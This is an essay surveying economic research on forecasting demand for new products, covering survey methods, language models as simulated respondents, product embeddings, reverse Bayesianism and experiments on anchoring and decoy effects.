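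Devesh Raval, Ted Rosenbaum and Nathan Wilson studied the loss of an existing good, rather than the arrival of a new one, in *Using Disaster-Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand* (2022). Earthquakes, tornadoes and Hurricane Sandy had suddenly closed several American hospitals. The researchers fitted standard models to patients' choices before each disaster and predicted where each closed hospital's patients would go.

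When a large share of patients moved to one particular hospital, all the standard models predicted too small a share. This may be partly because some patients dislike travelling much more than others with similar records, so they choose the next nearest hospital. Some doctors also moved their practices after the disasters, and their patients may have followed them. Letting the taste weight for distance vary between patients for unrecorded reasons improved the predictions considerably, as similar changes had improved predictions of second choices among cars.

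In a related 2021 study, the same researchers tried machine-learning methods, which look for patterns in the data without starting from a theory of choice. These methods predicted better than the traditional models overall, but their advantage shrank for patients whose options had changed the most. A method that reproduces past choices very well may depend on the old options still being available.

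### The record for railways

Official forecasts for new railways have usually been far too high. *How (in)accurate are demand forecasts in public works projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) covers 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Forecasters had overestimated passenger numbers for nine out of ten rail projects, by an average of 106 per cent, which means the average railway carried about half the passengers expected. A 2012 study by Nicolaisen, which included 31 rail projects in Scandinavia and Britain, found a much smaller average overestimate of 20 per cent.

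Road forecasts in the larger study had little overall bias, with actual traffic about 9.5 per cent higher than predicted on average. But half of the forecasts were off by more than 20 per cent. A new road is about as familiar as a new good can be, so errors of that size seem common even when buyers know what they are getting.

The novelty of trains doesn't fully explain the larger rail errors. A city that wants money for a railway has a reason to forecast high ridership, and forecasters must also predict population, jobs and fuel prices years ahead. Forecasts for a familiar service can also be far off. By 1995, the Bay Area's BART had been running for more than twenty years, so planners no longer had to guess how commuters felt about it. That year, they predicted 16,500 weekday riders for a new station at Millbrae, but fourteen years after it opened, the station had 7,000 (Dawid, 2017, *Why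 was BART's Ridership Forecast for Millbrae Station So Wildly Off-Base?*).

American forecasts of transit ridership have improved, but *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still finds substantial errors. It attributes some of the recent shortfall to ride-hailing services, a new good that most of the forecasters could not have included. When GAO examined eight transit projects, only two had completed a comparison of forecast and actual ridership. Both had about 30 per cent fewer riders than predicted, which their sponsors blamed on optimistic assumptions in the travel models.

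Voulgaris (2020) finds in *Trust in forecasts?* that forecasts for commuter rail have been less accurate than those for other kinds of transit. The error was significantly related to how long construction took, but not to how long planning took.

### Asking people about goods that do not exist

McFadden says economists have since learned to forecast demand for innovative products much better by asking people what they would choose in carefully designed hypothetical situations. The usual method is conjoint analysis, which the marketing professor Paul Green developed at the Wharton School. Respondents see descriptions of several products and rank them, rate them or choose one. Researchers use many such answers to estimate how much respondents value each characteristic.

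Conjoint analysis can estimate the value of a feature that no product yet has, such as a DVD drive in a computer in 1995. A survey that year could have offered people an ordinary computer for £1,000 and an otherwise identical one with a DVD drive for £1,200. If half chose each, the drive would have been worth about £200 to the typical respondent. The researcher could have varied speed and memory in other questions to value those characteristics too, and then forecast demand for any combination.

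Survey respondents have to understand what they are being offered. People who have never watched a DVD may struggle to judge whether a player is worth £200. They may also guess at anything the description leaves out, and when the list of characteristics is long, respondents often consider only one or two. Surveys also usually tell everyone that the product exists and what it does, whereas a real shopper may never hear of it.

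Researchers often check a conjoint study by holding back a few of its questions and predicting the answers. This tests whether people answer consistently, which is an easier test than predicting what they buy. In *Real World Performance of Choice-Based Conjoint Models* (2002), Martin Natter and Markus Feurstein compared four commercial studies, covering 43 products, with about two years of weekly sales data. Models that allowed tastes to differ between people predicted the held-back answers better than a model that gave everyone the same tastes, but they were no better at predicting actual market shares.

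Survey answers can predict choices better when they have real consequences. Min Ding, Rajdeep Grewal and John Liechty ran a conjoint study in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime (*Incentive-Aligned Conjoint Analysis*, 2005). Some diners answered hypothetical questions. Others knew that their answers could determine the meal they would receive and pay for, and those answers better predicted what people ordered from a new set of dinner specials.

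The products in both studies were close to ones people already bought. Natter and Feurstein's were existing groceries at different prices, and the diners had presumably eaten Chinese food before. A company also can't give respondents a product it hasn't made yet, so the method that worked in the restaurant is hardest to use for the most novel goods.

### Products people cannot easily imagine

*Measuring Preferences for Really New Products* (Hoeffler, 2003) distinguishes improved versions of familiar products from "really new" ones, which let people do something they could not do before. A film camera with a better lens is an improved version, but digital cameras were really new when they arrived because they let people look at a picture straight away and take hundreds without buying film.

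Hoeffler's experiments indicate that people are much less certain how useful a really new product would be to them than a less novel one. To value it, they have to imagine when they would use it, what they would stop doing and how hard it would be to learn. Someone asked again later may imagine different uses and give a different answer. Standard methods therefore measure preferences for really new products less reliably, even when respondents answer honestly. Hoeffler found that people's answers improved if they first imagined using the product in their own lives.

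This problem differs from the missing constant in the BART forecast. The economist there had no data on a characteristic that commuters could judge well once the trains were running. Hoeffler's respondents don't yet know their own valuations, so a better survey can't simply collect them.

Glen Urban and his colleagues at MIT tried to give people experience of a new product before it arrived. In a method they called information acceleration, respondents used a computer to visit a virtual showroom, read newspaper articles supposedly written in the future, and hear from people playing earlier buyers. *Premarket Forecasting of Really-New Products* (1996), by Urban, Bruce Weinberg and John Hauser, describes an early application to an electric car for General Motors. Drivers needed to consider how far the car would go between charges and what owning one would be like once charging points were common.

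The method was never properly tested on the electric car. General Motors launched the EV1 in 1996 but only leased it, in a few places, and made just over a thousand. The low numbers could reflect either weak demand or how few people were offered the car.

In *Information Acceleration* (1997), Urban and five colleagues discuss how to validate the method in the field. One approach is to check whether people respond to a simulated showroom as they do to a real one. If they don't, the forecasts are unlikely to be accurate. But even a perfect simulation of a showroom leaves out years of ownership, and its makers have to invent the future newspaper articles shown to respondents. If those articles describe charging points that nobody builds, the survey may accurately measure demand for the car under conditions that never occur.

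### Language models as survey respondents

Market researchers have recently begun asking their questions of language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text. Researchers can use a model to generate answers from thousands of imaginary customers at little cost, even about products that do not exist.

In *Using GPT for Market Research* (2023), James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to choose between products with different features and prices. The simulated customers were willing to pay realistic amounts, comparable to estimates from human surveys.

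The researchers then trained the model further on people's answers to earlier surveys. This brought its answers closer to human ones for a new feature of the same kind of product. They found no similar improvement for a new product category, or when they compared different groups of customers.

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), by Benjamin Maier and colleagues, reports a larger comparison, using 57 surveys about personal-care products with 9,300 human responses. When the researchers asked language models simulating customers for a score from one to five, the answers clustered unrealistically. They therefore asked for a short written reaction and used a second model to work out which score it most resembled. The resulting product ratings agreed with people's ratings about 90 per cent as well as two sets of human ratings would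 agree with each other.

That is a strong result for toothpaste and similar goods, about which there are a vast number of opinions online. The models in both studies have since been superseded, and newer ones may do better. But both studies measured success by agreement with human survey answers rather than with sales. If people misjudge how much they would use an unfamiliar product, a language model that imitates them perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

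Such a model is also hard to test against past sales. A system asked in 2026 to forecast demand for the 1984 minivan was probably trained on accounts of the minivan's great success. A fair test would need a product launched after the model's training data end, with the forecast recorded before the first sales figures appear.

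## Can the relevant characteristics be listed in advance?

A forecast based on characteristics depends on having the right list of them. Before BART opened, Train could calculate its fares and journey times, but he didn't know what would put people off walking to the stations. Lancaster admitted in his 1971 book *Consumer Demand* that finding the relevant characteristics was the basic operational problem of his approach.

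Lancaster did think the problem had a definite answer, because he took characteristics to be objective and the same for everyone, like the grams of fibre in a box of cereal. If every relevant characteristic is like this, an economist can measure a new good in a laboratory and fill in its column of the consumption technology before anyone has tried it.

### Characteristics that buyers perceive

Suppose a shop sells two brands of the same painkiller in the same dose, at 50p and £2. Advertisements have persuaded some shoppers that the £2 brand works faster. On an objective list of characteristics, the £2 brand is dominated, so nobody should buy it.

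An economist could call these purchases mistakes, or could add "perceived speed" to the list of characteristics. Adding it explains the sales, but a packet's characteristics then differ from one shopper to the next, and the maker can alter them with a new campaign without changing the pill. To forecast sales of a third brand, the economist would have to know how its maker planned to advertise it and whether shoppers would believe the claims.

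It is hard to list the relevant characteristics without including consumers' perceptions. Wierenga derived the characteristics of vegetables from shoppers' ratings, and the simulated Mercedes outsold the simulated Toyota only because of its maker's reputation.

Advertising also blurs Lancaster's distinction between what a good contains and how much people value those contents. If a cereal sells better after a campaign about fibre, shoppers may believe it has more fibre than before, or they may care more about fibre. Sales of that cereal alone can't show which, because its appeal depends on how much shoppers value fibre multiplied by how much they think the cereal contains. Sales of other high-fibre cereals might, since they should rise only if people care more about fibre. Someone planning a new high-fibre cereal would benefit if shoppers cared more about fibre, but not if they only changed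 their beliefs about the advertised cereal.

### Who draws up the list?

Lancaster's theory makes the nomenclature assumption too, as Gradoz points out. It takes its list of characteristics as given, just as the older theory does with goods. It might start with vitamins and calories, for example, without explaining why those are the characteristics that matter.

Even models in which firms design their own products fix the list of characteristics in advance. In Harold Hotelling's 1929 model, shops choose where to stand along a street. Their choices determine the range of products, but Hotelling assumes that location is what distinguishes them. In Rosen's model of hedonic prices, firms can offer any combination of characteristics, but only from a fixed set.

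The economist Yoram Barzel offered an explanation of where such lists come from. As Gradoz recounts, Barzel pointed out in 1982 that sellers describe their goods only as far as it pays them to. Customers care about how much juice an orange holds, but oranges sell for too little to cover the cost of measuring it, so sellers describe them by weight, which is cheap to measure. Diamonds are valuable enough to justify measuring their colour, cut and flaws, and this careful grading is also one reason they fetch high prices.

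If Barzel is right, the data an economist can easily get will cover whatever was worth measuring about the old goods. Weight was a characteristic of every desktop computer, but few buyers had reason to ask about it, so a researcher who relied on advertised specifications might have had no figure for it. Weight then became one of the main things to know about a laptop.

A characteristic can also drop off the list because its measure stops working. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, notes that earlier hedonic research never priced a product whose quality was estimated from test scores that saturate. Once most AI models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the score no longer distinguishes a good model from a better one. An economist who relies on that test will record the two as identical, even if buyers notice a difference.

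### Too many characteristics, or too few

An economist who is afraid of leaving something out may want to list everything. Taken to the extreme, this gives each good a characteristic of its own. The tea drinker gets "tea-ness" from tea and "biscuit-ness" from biscuits, and when coffee arrives the consumption technology becomes

| | Tea | Biscuits | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea-ness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
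| Biscuit-ness | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee-ness | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With this matrix, z = Bx reduces to z = x, so the characteristics are just the goods under other names, and U(z) is the old utility function over goods. Coffee adds a row as well as a column to B, so U, which takes only two inputs, would need a third. The model fits any purchases that the older theory fits, but it predicts nothing about coffee. Petrin's "minivan" characteristic had the same problem on a smaller scale.

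The opposite extreme is a list with one entry, "satisfaction", which every good supplies in some amount. U then never needs another input. But filling in the column for coffee requires knowing how much coffee would satisfy the tea drinker, which was the original question.

A useful list lies between these extremes. It has to be general enough to describe the new good without adding a characteristic, and concrete enough that somebody can measure the good's characteristics without asking the buyer what the good is worth to her.

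It doesn't much matter what the characteristics are called, or even whether they have names. The earlier cereal example used sweetness and fibre. We could instead describe each cereal by its "total" (sweetness plus fibre) and its "balance" (sweetness minus fibre):

| Good | Sweetness, fibre | Total, balance | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1 | 5, 3 | £2 |
| B | 1.5, 6 | 7.5, −4.5 | £3 |
| C | 3, 3 | 6, 0 | ? |

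For somebody who buys both A and B, the prices now imply that a unit of total is worth 40p and a unit of balance is worth nothing. Her reservation price for C is 6 × 40p, or £2.40, as before. Predictions also stay the same under any other reversible mixing of the characteristics. If M is an invertible matrix, an economist can replace the matrix B with MB and U(z) with U(M⁻¹z) without changing any prediction.

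An economist therefore doesn't need to name characteristics such as "sweetness", as long as she has a rule for assigning the new good a number on each one.

### Characteristics learned from text and pictures

Hausman remarked that a characteristics model of French champagne would need a way to measure the bubbles. Economists have recently tried to avoid such measurements by using a computer to find the characteristics.

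Economists usually start with a neural network that someone else has trained on a huge collection of text or images. The network turns a product's description or photograph into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, with similar numbers for similar products. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, then reduces the list to a few numbers that capture most of the differences between the products. The economists put these into an ordinary demand model, in place of listed characteristics such as size or speed, and estimate how people's taste weights for them vary.

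Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025), in *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, tested this on ten bestselling books. Their 9,265 participants saw each book's cover, description, genre, year, length and five customer reviews, with prices set at random between $3 and $7. Each participant said which book they would buy, then made a second choice from the other nine. The researchers fitted their models to the first choices alone. Because prices varied, those choices contained some information about which books were close substitutes. A high price for one self-help book might lead people to buy another. The researchers then used the second choices to check whether the models had correctly identified the close substitutes.

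| What the model used to tell the books apart | Reduction in error compared with a plain logit, per cent | Available before a book goes on sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 4.3 | Yes |
| Cover | 7.0 | Yes |
| Listed attributes, such as year and length | 11.7 | Yes |
| Description | 17 | Yes |
| Customer reviews | 23 | No |

Among people who first chose *Dopamine Detox*, a self-help book, 60 per cent picked one of the other two self-help books as their second choice. The plain logit predicted 25 per cent, the model with listed attributes 36 per cent and the model with reviews 44 per cent. People who first chose *The Ashes & The Star-Cursed King*, a fantasy novel, most often picked another book in the same series as their second choice, but all three models predicted a mystery.

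This is good evidence that descriptions and reviews contain characteristics that a conventional list leaves out. It is weaker evidence about new goods, because the model was fitted to choices participants made with all ten books on offer, and the test removed a familiar book rather than adding an unfamiliar one. The choices were also hypothetical.

Compiani and colleagues point out that researchers studying a product before its launch must build its embedding from material that already exists, such as marketing copy. That rules out customer reviews, which worked best. Product descriptions still did better than the listed attributes, so doing without reviews may be tolerable.

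A more serious obstacle is in the model's equation. Leaving out price and position on the page, reader i's utility from book j is

uᵢⱼ = δⱼ + θᵢ₁c₁ⱼ + θᵢ₂c₂ⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where c₁ⱼ and c₂ⱼ are the book's two learned characteristics, θᵢ₁ and θᵢ₂ are the reader's taste weights for them, and εᵢⱼ is her random taste for the book. The constant δⱼ measures how popular the book is on average. It absorbs whatever value the average reader puts on the two characteristics, so the model estimates only how readers differ from the average. Given the description of an eleventh book, it could suggest which of the ten would lose the largest share of their readers, but not how many readers the new book would attract. A researcher could look for a relation between the ten constants and the learned characteristics, but ten books are too few to reveal much.

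Compiani and colleagues also applied the method to 40 product categories on Amazon, using the 15 bestselling products in each. In every category, the learned characteristics improved the fit enough to justify the more complicated model. In four electronics categories, the learned characteristics fitted better than lists of 13 to 20 technical specifications. These comparisons used the same purchases to fit and evaluate the models, because the data contained no second choices.

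It was hard to guess which kind of data would be most informative. Text was more useful than pictures in three of the five clothing categories, even though pictures might seem the obvious choice for clothing. For Xbox games, pictures were better than descriptions or reviews. The researchers recommend collecting several kinds of data and using people's choices to select among them. This is sensible for products already on sale, but it means that an economist may not know where to look for the relevant characteristics until people have bought something.

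An embedding may also miss part of what people respond to. In *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals*, Christensen and Compiani (2026) treat embeddings as imperfect stand-ins for the true characteristics. A poor stand-in explains little about choices, so the model gives it little weight and its predictions move back towards those of a plain logit. Their correction adjusts the final result using the differences between predicted and actual choices. With it, the model found the closest substitute for 70 per cent of the books in the book experiment, up from 40 per cent. But the books were again known ones, and a product that nobody has bought provides no choices to compare with the predictions.

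### Asking people which products are alike

Economists can also learn characteristics from people's judgements of similarity. In *Triplet Embeddings for Demand Estimation*, Magnolfi, McClure and Sorensen (2025) asked survey respondents to compare three products at a time and say, for example, whether A was closer to B or to C. They then placed the products in a space with few dimensions so that the distances between them fitted the answers. These positions can replace measured characteristics in a model like Petrin's. In a model like Hausman's, which has no characteristics, the distances can constrain the estimates of how strongly one brand's price affects another's sales. The study applied the method to breakfast cereals already on sale and did not forecast demand for a new brand.

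Such a survey could in principle include a product that doesn't exist yet, as long as respondents understood the description. Their answers would reflect perceived characteristics rather than Lancaster's objective ones. Perceived characteristics may predict purchases better, but they could change once people had tried the product.

Other researchers infer similarity from what people do online. McClure built a map of hotels in Orange County, California, from the alternatives that Google Travel recommends for each one. Armona, Lewis and Zervas (2024) learned hotels' characteristics from the browsing histories of people searching for hotels, and found that closeness in the resulting space predicted competition. When a new hotel opened, the hotels closest to it in this space lost the most market share.

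This is closer to a test on new goods than the book experiment, because real hotels entered the market. But the method can place a hotel only after people start looking it up. It also predicts which rivals will lose business, whereas a new hotel's owner would probably care more about how many rooms she could fill.

### Predicting prices for products the model has not seen

The clearest test on withheld products concerns prices rather than choices. In *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2023) studied tens of millions of clothing products that Amazon sold between 2013 and 2018. They turned each product's text and photograph into an embedding, then trained a separate network to predict the product's price in each month from that embedding. They withheld a random fifth of the products from this network's training.

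For these products, the predictions explained between 80 and 90 per cent of the variation in prices. A regression using only each product's category and sub-category explained between 30 and 45 per cent. The network was about as accurate for products that were not variants of anything in the training data, so it wasn't just learning the price of a blue shirt from the same shirt in red.

Given a picture and description of a dress that wasn't in its training data, the network could estimate the price fairly well. But the researchers chose the withheld products at random from the same months as the training products, so the network had been trained on the prices of millions of other garments from the month it was predicting. Pakes tried something harder when he priced each year's computers from the previous year's data. The clothing network couldn't do the same, because it learns a separate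 set of weights for each month and needs retraining when new data arrive. Its accuracy also fell over the period, possibly because the range of products had grown.

Random selection also makes it unlikely that the withheld fifth contained a kind of garment missing from the rest. Predicting the price of the first waterproof jacket would be a very different test from predicting the price of one more jacket in a catalogue of thousands. Even an accurate prediction would not measure what the jacket was worth to its buyers, since hedonic regressions estimate market prices.

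An embedding gives coordinates to any new good, which can hide the fact that no earlier product had one of its features. Suppose a network trained only on computers without DVD drives is used to price the first computer with one. It would turn the words "DVD drive" into coordinates like any other words. Those coordinates might place the machine near computers with large disks or good sound, and the network would then price it like them. That price could be a good guess, but it would be based on how people write about DVDs rather than on what they have paid for a DVD drive.

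### When somebody discovers a new consequence

No method of compiling the list can supply a taste weight for a characteristic that nobody has yet been able to choose. Economists who study decisions under uncertainty have asked which beliefs and preferences a person can keep when her list of possible outcomes grows. The best-known answer is in Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013).

In their model, a decision maker chooses between acts without knowing what consequence each will have. She gives probabilities to the possible states of the world, where a state specifies the consequence of every act. Suppose a patient can take an old drug or a new one, and knows of two consequences, recovering and staying ill. There are four possible states, since each drug may or may not work.

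She then discovers a third possible consequence, which is that a drug may cure her but damage her hearing. With two drugs and three consequences there are nine states. The theory requires the old four to keep their relative probabilities. If she gives a total probability of 10 per cent to the new states, each old probability shrinks by a tenth:

| State | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both drugs work | 40% | 36% |
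| Only the old drug works | 10% | 9% |
| Only the new drug works | 30% | 27% |
| Neither drug works | 20% | 18% |
| New drug cures her but damages her hearing | not considered | 10% |

In ordinary Bayesian updating, a person rules out some states and spreads their probability over the rest in proportion to their existing probabilities. Here she adds states and takes probability from the old ones in the same proportion, which is why the theory is called reverse Bayesianism. The theory doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get, so the 10 per cent has to come from another source, such as a doctor.

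The rule can seem wrong when the discovery is also evidence about the old states. The patient might conclude from the news about hearing that the new drug is more powerful than she thought, and so more likely to cure her. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the theory to allow a discovery to rule out states that the patient had thought possible.

The theory also keeps her preferences about risk fixed. Karni and Vierø assume that her ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts she is considering. If she used to prefer a guaranteed outcome to a gamble between two others, she still does. In an earlier version of the paper, Karni and Vierø (2012) justified a similar assumption on the grounds that people's preferences over the satisfaction of basic needs don't change. That is close to Lancaster's view that people want goods for what the goods supply.

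This answers part of Lancaster's complaint against the older theory of demand, because an economist no longer has to discard everything known about the decision maker when the list grows. We can set the utility of staying ill at 0 and of full recovery at 1, and both values stay the same after the discovery. But none of the lotteries she had ranked before included hearing damage, so her earlier preferences place no limit on its utility.

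The usual way to find that utility is to offer her a new choice. If she is indifferent between being cured with damaged hearing and taking a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of full recovery and a 30 per cent chance of staying ill, the utility is 0.7. A musician who had made all the same earlier choices might prefer staying ill to being cured with damaged hearing, which would give a negative utility, and the theory would fit her equally well.

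Which drug she should take can depend on this number. Suppose the old drug would have cured her in half of the cases where the new drug would damage her hearing. The old drug then has an expected utility of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.05, or 0.50. The new drug has an expected utility of 0.36 + 0.27 + 0.10u, where u is the utility of being cured with damaged hearing. She should take the new drug if u is above −1.3 and the old one if it is below. Everything in this calculation except u and the probabilities of the new states carries over from before the discovery.

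Hearing damage is fairly easy to value, because most people have some idea of what it would be like. An economist could use that knowledge by describing the damage in terms of characteristics the patient already cares about, such as being able to follow a conversation. Karni and Vierø's theory has no place for such a description, because it treats consequences as labels, much as the older theory of demand treated goods as numbered axes.

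Karni and Vierø (2014) extend the theory to a decision maker who suspects there are consequences she can't yet imagine. She assigns a probability to discovering one and a utility to whatever it turns out to be. A patient who assigns the unknown a low utility will avoid untested drugs, while a more adventurous one may want to try them. But this utility applies to the unknown in general, so if a drug turns out to damage her hearing, the patient still has to decide how much she minds that.

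## Do people's taste weights stay the same when a new good appears?

People have long been able to choose fibre and speed in shops, unlike hearing damage, so economists can estimate taste weights for these characteristics. They then assume that the same weights apply to a new good. If a buyer valued fibre at 40p a unit before cereal C went on sale, they assume she still values it at 40p a unit afterwards, in any cereal.

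Market data give mixed evidence on whether taste weights stay the same. Forecasts of school choices in Boston assumed that they do and were fairly accurate, but most coefficients in the Amsterdam transport model changed when the new metro line opened. Coefficients can also change for reasons unrelated to taste. Experiments are a cleaner test because the researcher controls what people know and what they can choose.

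### A price for an unpleasant noise

In an experiment reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. The researchers chose a noise because it has no market price and people could experience it fully before valuing it. They asked some participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, under rules that made honest answers the best strategy.

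Participants who started with the 50-cent question asked for 60 cents on average, and those who started with the 10-cent question asked for 40. The gap did not noticeably narrow over nine rounds. But both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and the ratios between their prices for different durations were about the same. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. The opening figure, or anchor, affects the general level of people's prices, which they then adjust sensibly for duration.

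Another experiment used participants' own social security numbers as anchors. People with high numbers asked for an average of $5.76 to hear noises lasting up to ten minutes, compared with $3.55 for people with low numbers. When participants ranked the noise against annoyances such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste, the anchor had no detectable effect. They seemed to know roughly how unpleasant the noise was, but not how much money to ask for hearing it.

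An economist who saw only one of these groups could fit an orderly model in which each second of noise has a cost, and could probably predict the group's price for 45 seconds quite well. The model would fail for the other group, and the economist could not tell this from one group's data.

Ariely and colleagues also tried an auction, in which 53 students competed in small groups to be paid for listening. These were the average bids:

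| Anchor | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $0.24 | $0.38 | $0.67 |
| $1 | $0.47 | $1.32 | $2.11 |

Bids became more alike within each group but not between groups with different anchors. Here the anchor may have changed the relative prices of the noises as well as their general level. The average bid for the longest noise was 2.8 times that for the shortest after the low anchor and 4.5 times after the high one, although a few very high bids could have distorted these averages.

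A final experiment did not involve money. Participants chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. People whose opening question mentioned one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for people whose question mentioned three minutes. This result is a bigger problem for characteristics models than the others, because taste weights are supposed to measure how people trade one thing off against another.

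### Smaller effects in later experiments

In the same paper's best-known experiment, 55 business students said whether they would buy each of six ordinary products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Nearly all the students still offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

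Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated this experiment in 2012 with anchors from a random number generator and found no significant effect. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) ran new versions to find out why the results differed. The table compares what people with anchors in the highest and lowest fifths would pay. A ratio of 1 would mean the anchor made no difference.

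| Experiment | Participants | Highest fifth's offer divided by lowest fifth's |
|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | 2.2 to 3.5 |
| Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis | 78 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first study | 116 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Yoon and colleagues, second study | 82 | 1.3 to 2.2 |

One possible explanation for the disagreement was that people think their social security number is informative. In an earlier study of anchoring, between 15 and 34 per cent of participants had said that it was. But Yoon and colleagues found about the same effect when participants drew a numbered card from a deck. Whether the experiment took place in a classroom or a laboratory also made no difference, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

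The noise experiments have caused a similar dispute. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated one of them and reported that it failed to replicate. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied on their blog Data Colada that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Both claims can be true if the replication was small, because a small experiment may fail to find a significant effect without ruling out a large one.

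*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviews 53 later studies of what people will pay or accept, and reports weaker and less consistent anchoring effects than the early studies found. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds a large average effect across judgements of every kind, including factual ones. The effect is smaller, or absent, when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake.

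Most anchors in real markets, such as list prices, discounts and the prices of similar goods, contain real information, and they may influence a shopper more than a random number on a card. Experience may partly protect her from anchoring. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, found that anchors had more effect on the wage demands of people with less education and less time in the labour market.

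Several studies cited by Yoon and colleagues found that anchors had less influence when they lay far outside the range of plausible prices. This fits an explanation suggested by Ariely and colleagues, in which a buyer starts with a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for a bottle of wine. An arbitrary influence can determine her first choice within that range, and she then tries to keep her later choices consistent with it.

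### The first product in a category

Companies that enter a market early often keep a large share of it for decades. The usual explanations are that they take the best position first, or that customers avoid the expense or trouble of switching. Carpenter and Nakamoto (1989), in *Consumer Preference Formation and Pioneering Advantage*, proposed that people also learn what to want from the first successful product. Their example is Vaseline, which went on sale in 1880 as a pure, translucent jelly for treating wounds. It worked, so buyers concluded that a good petroleum jelly should be translucent, and later, opaque brands seemed worse to them.

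Forty-eight business students took part in a test of the idea, which used imaginary computer programs that searched for student grants. One program found six to eight sources of money in 40 minutes, and another found 18 to 20 in 90 minutes. Each student read about one of these two first and imagined that it had won them a grant. Half of the students then wrote down why it had worked, while the others read an expert analysis of the ideal program. An hour after seeing the later programs, everyone divided 100 points among all six programs.

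Students without expert advice gave the 40-minute program about twice as many points as the 90-minute one if they had seen the 40-minute program first, and gave the 90-minute program more points if they had seen that one first. The expert analysis, which always favoured the characteristics of the program that students had not seen first, removed the advantage of being seen first.

A second experiment measured taste weights directly. Fifty-five business students imagined that they had bought a down quilt and been satisfied with it. For some, the quilt had pure goose down and a synthetic cover; for others, mixed goose and duck down and a cotton cover. They later ranked eight new quilts. Students whose first quilt had pure goose down ranked a quilt 1.31 places lower if it had mixed down instead, and students whose first quilt had a cotton cover ranked a quilt 1.77 places lower if it had a synthetic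 one.

The most relevant result for new goods is about price. Before the ranking, some students had seen a second quilt, and this affected how much a lower price improved a quilt's position:

| What students had seen | Places gained from a lower price |
|---|---|
| One quilt | 0.67 |
| One quilt and a cheaper copy | 1.53 |
| Two different quilts at the same price | 2.23 |

The arrival of a second product therefore changed the weight on price, at least among these students. Because they ranked a fixed set of quilts, we can't tell from the figures whether they came to care more about money or less about down and covers. Either change would make a forecast based on their earlier weights inaccurate.

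These were small experiments about imaginary purchases, and the first one has a simple explanation without any change in taste. The students wanted a program that would find them money. They had one piece of evidence about what such a program looks like, and they abandoned it when an expert gave them better evidence. This explanation works less well for a product like cola, since no expert can tell people how sweet they like it.

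### An option that nobody should choose

A new good can also affect choices between old goods even if nobody buys it. Suppose a couple is choosing between a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away and a three-star restaurant five minutes away. They then hear of a four-star restaurant 35 minutes away. It is lower rated and farther away than the five-star one, so they should ignore it.

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that people's taste weights often change when a new good appears. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), they asked students to choose between products in several categories, including cars, beer and restaurants. Adding an option that was worse than one product in every respect, but not worse than the other in every respect, made the students more likely to choose the first product. For example, if people were choosing between a distant five-star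 restaurant and a nearby three-star one, adding a four-star restaurant even farther away would lead more of them to choose the five-star restaurant.

Standard discrete-choice models can't produce this result, even with varied taste weights and a random taste for products. In these models, if prices and everything else stay the same, a new option can take buyers from existing options but can't increase any of their shares. The models could explain the students' choices only if adding a restaurant that nobody wants to visit raised the weight the students put on quality.

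Other researchers have often failed to reproduce the effect. In 2014, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported finding it reliably in only 11 of 91 attempts. That same year, in *The Limits of Attraction*, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it was common when people saw both characteristics as numbers, but rare when they saw a photograph or sampled the product. Huber and his colleagues replied that the effect requires people to notice that one option is worse than another, and not to already have a strong preference between the two main ones.

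Those conditions limit how much the effect distorts demand forecasts. It should matter most for goods that people compare by their specifications, such as computers, and for buyers who were already undecided. But undecided buyers often determine how many customers a new product will win.

### Do people discover their tastes or make them up?

Psychologists and economists have explained such results very differently. Many psychologists believe that people construct their preferences when they have to choose. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found early evidence for this in the 1970s, when they offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ready answer, so they work one out,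 using a method that depends on the question.

George Stigler and Gary Becker took nearly the opposite view in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They treated basic tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and tried to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, knowledge and skill. Their theory resembles Lancaster's in that people want goods for what they can produce with them. For example, a music lover uses her time and knowledge of music to produce what Stigler and Becker call music appreciation.

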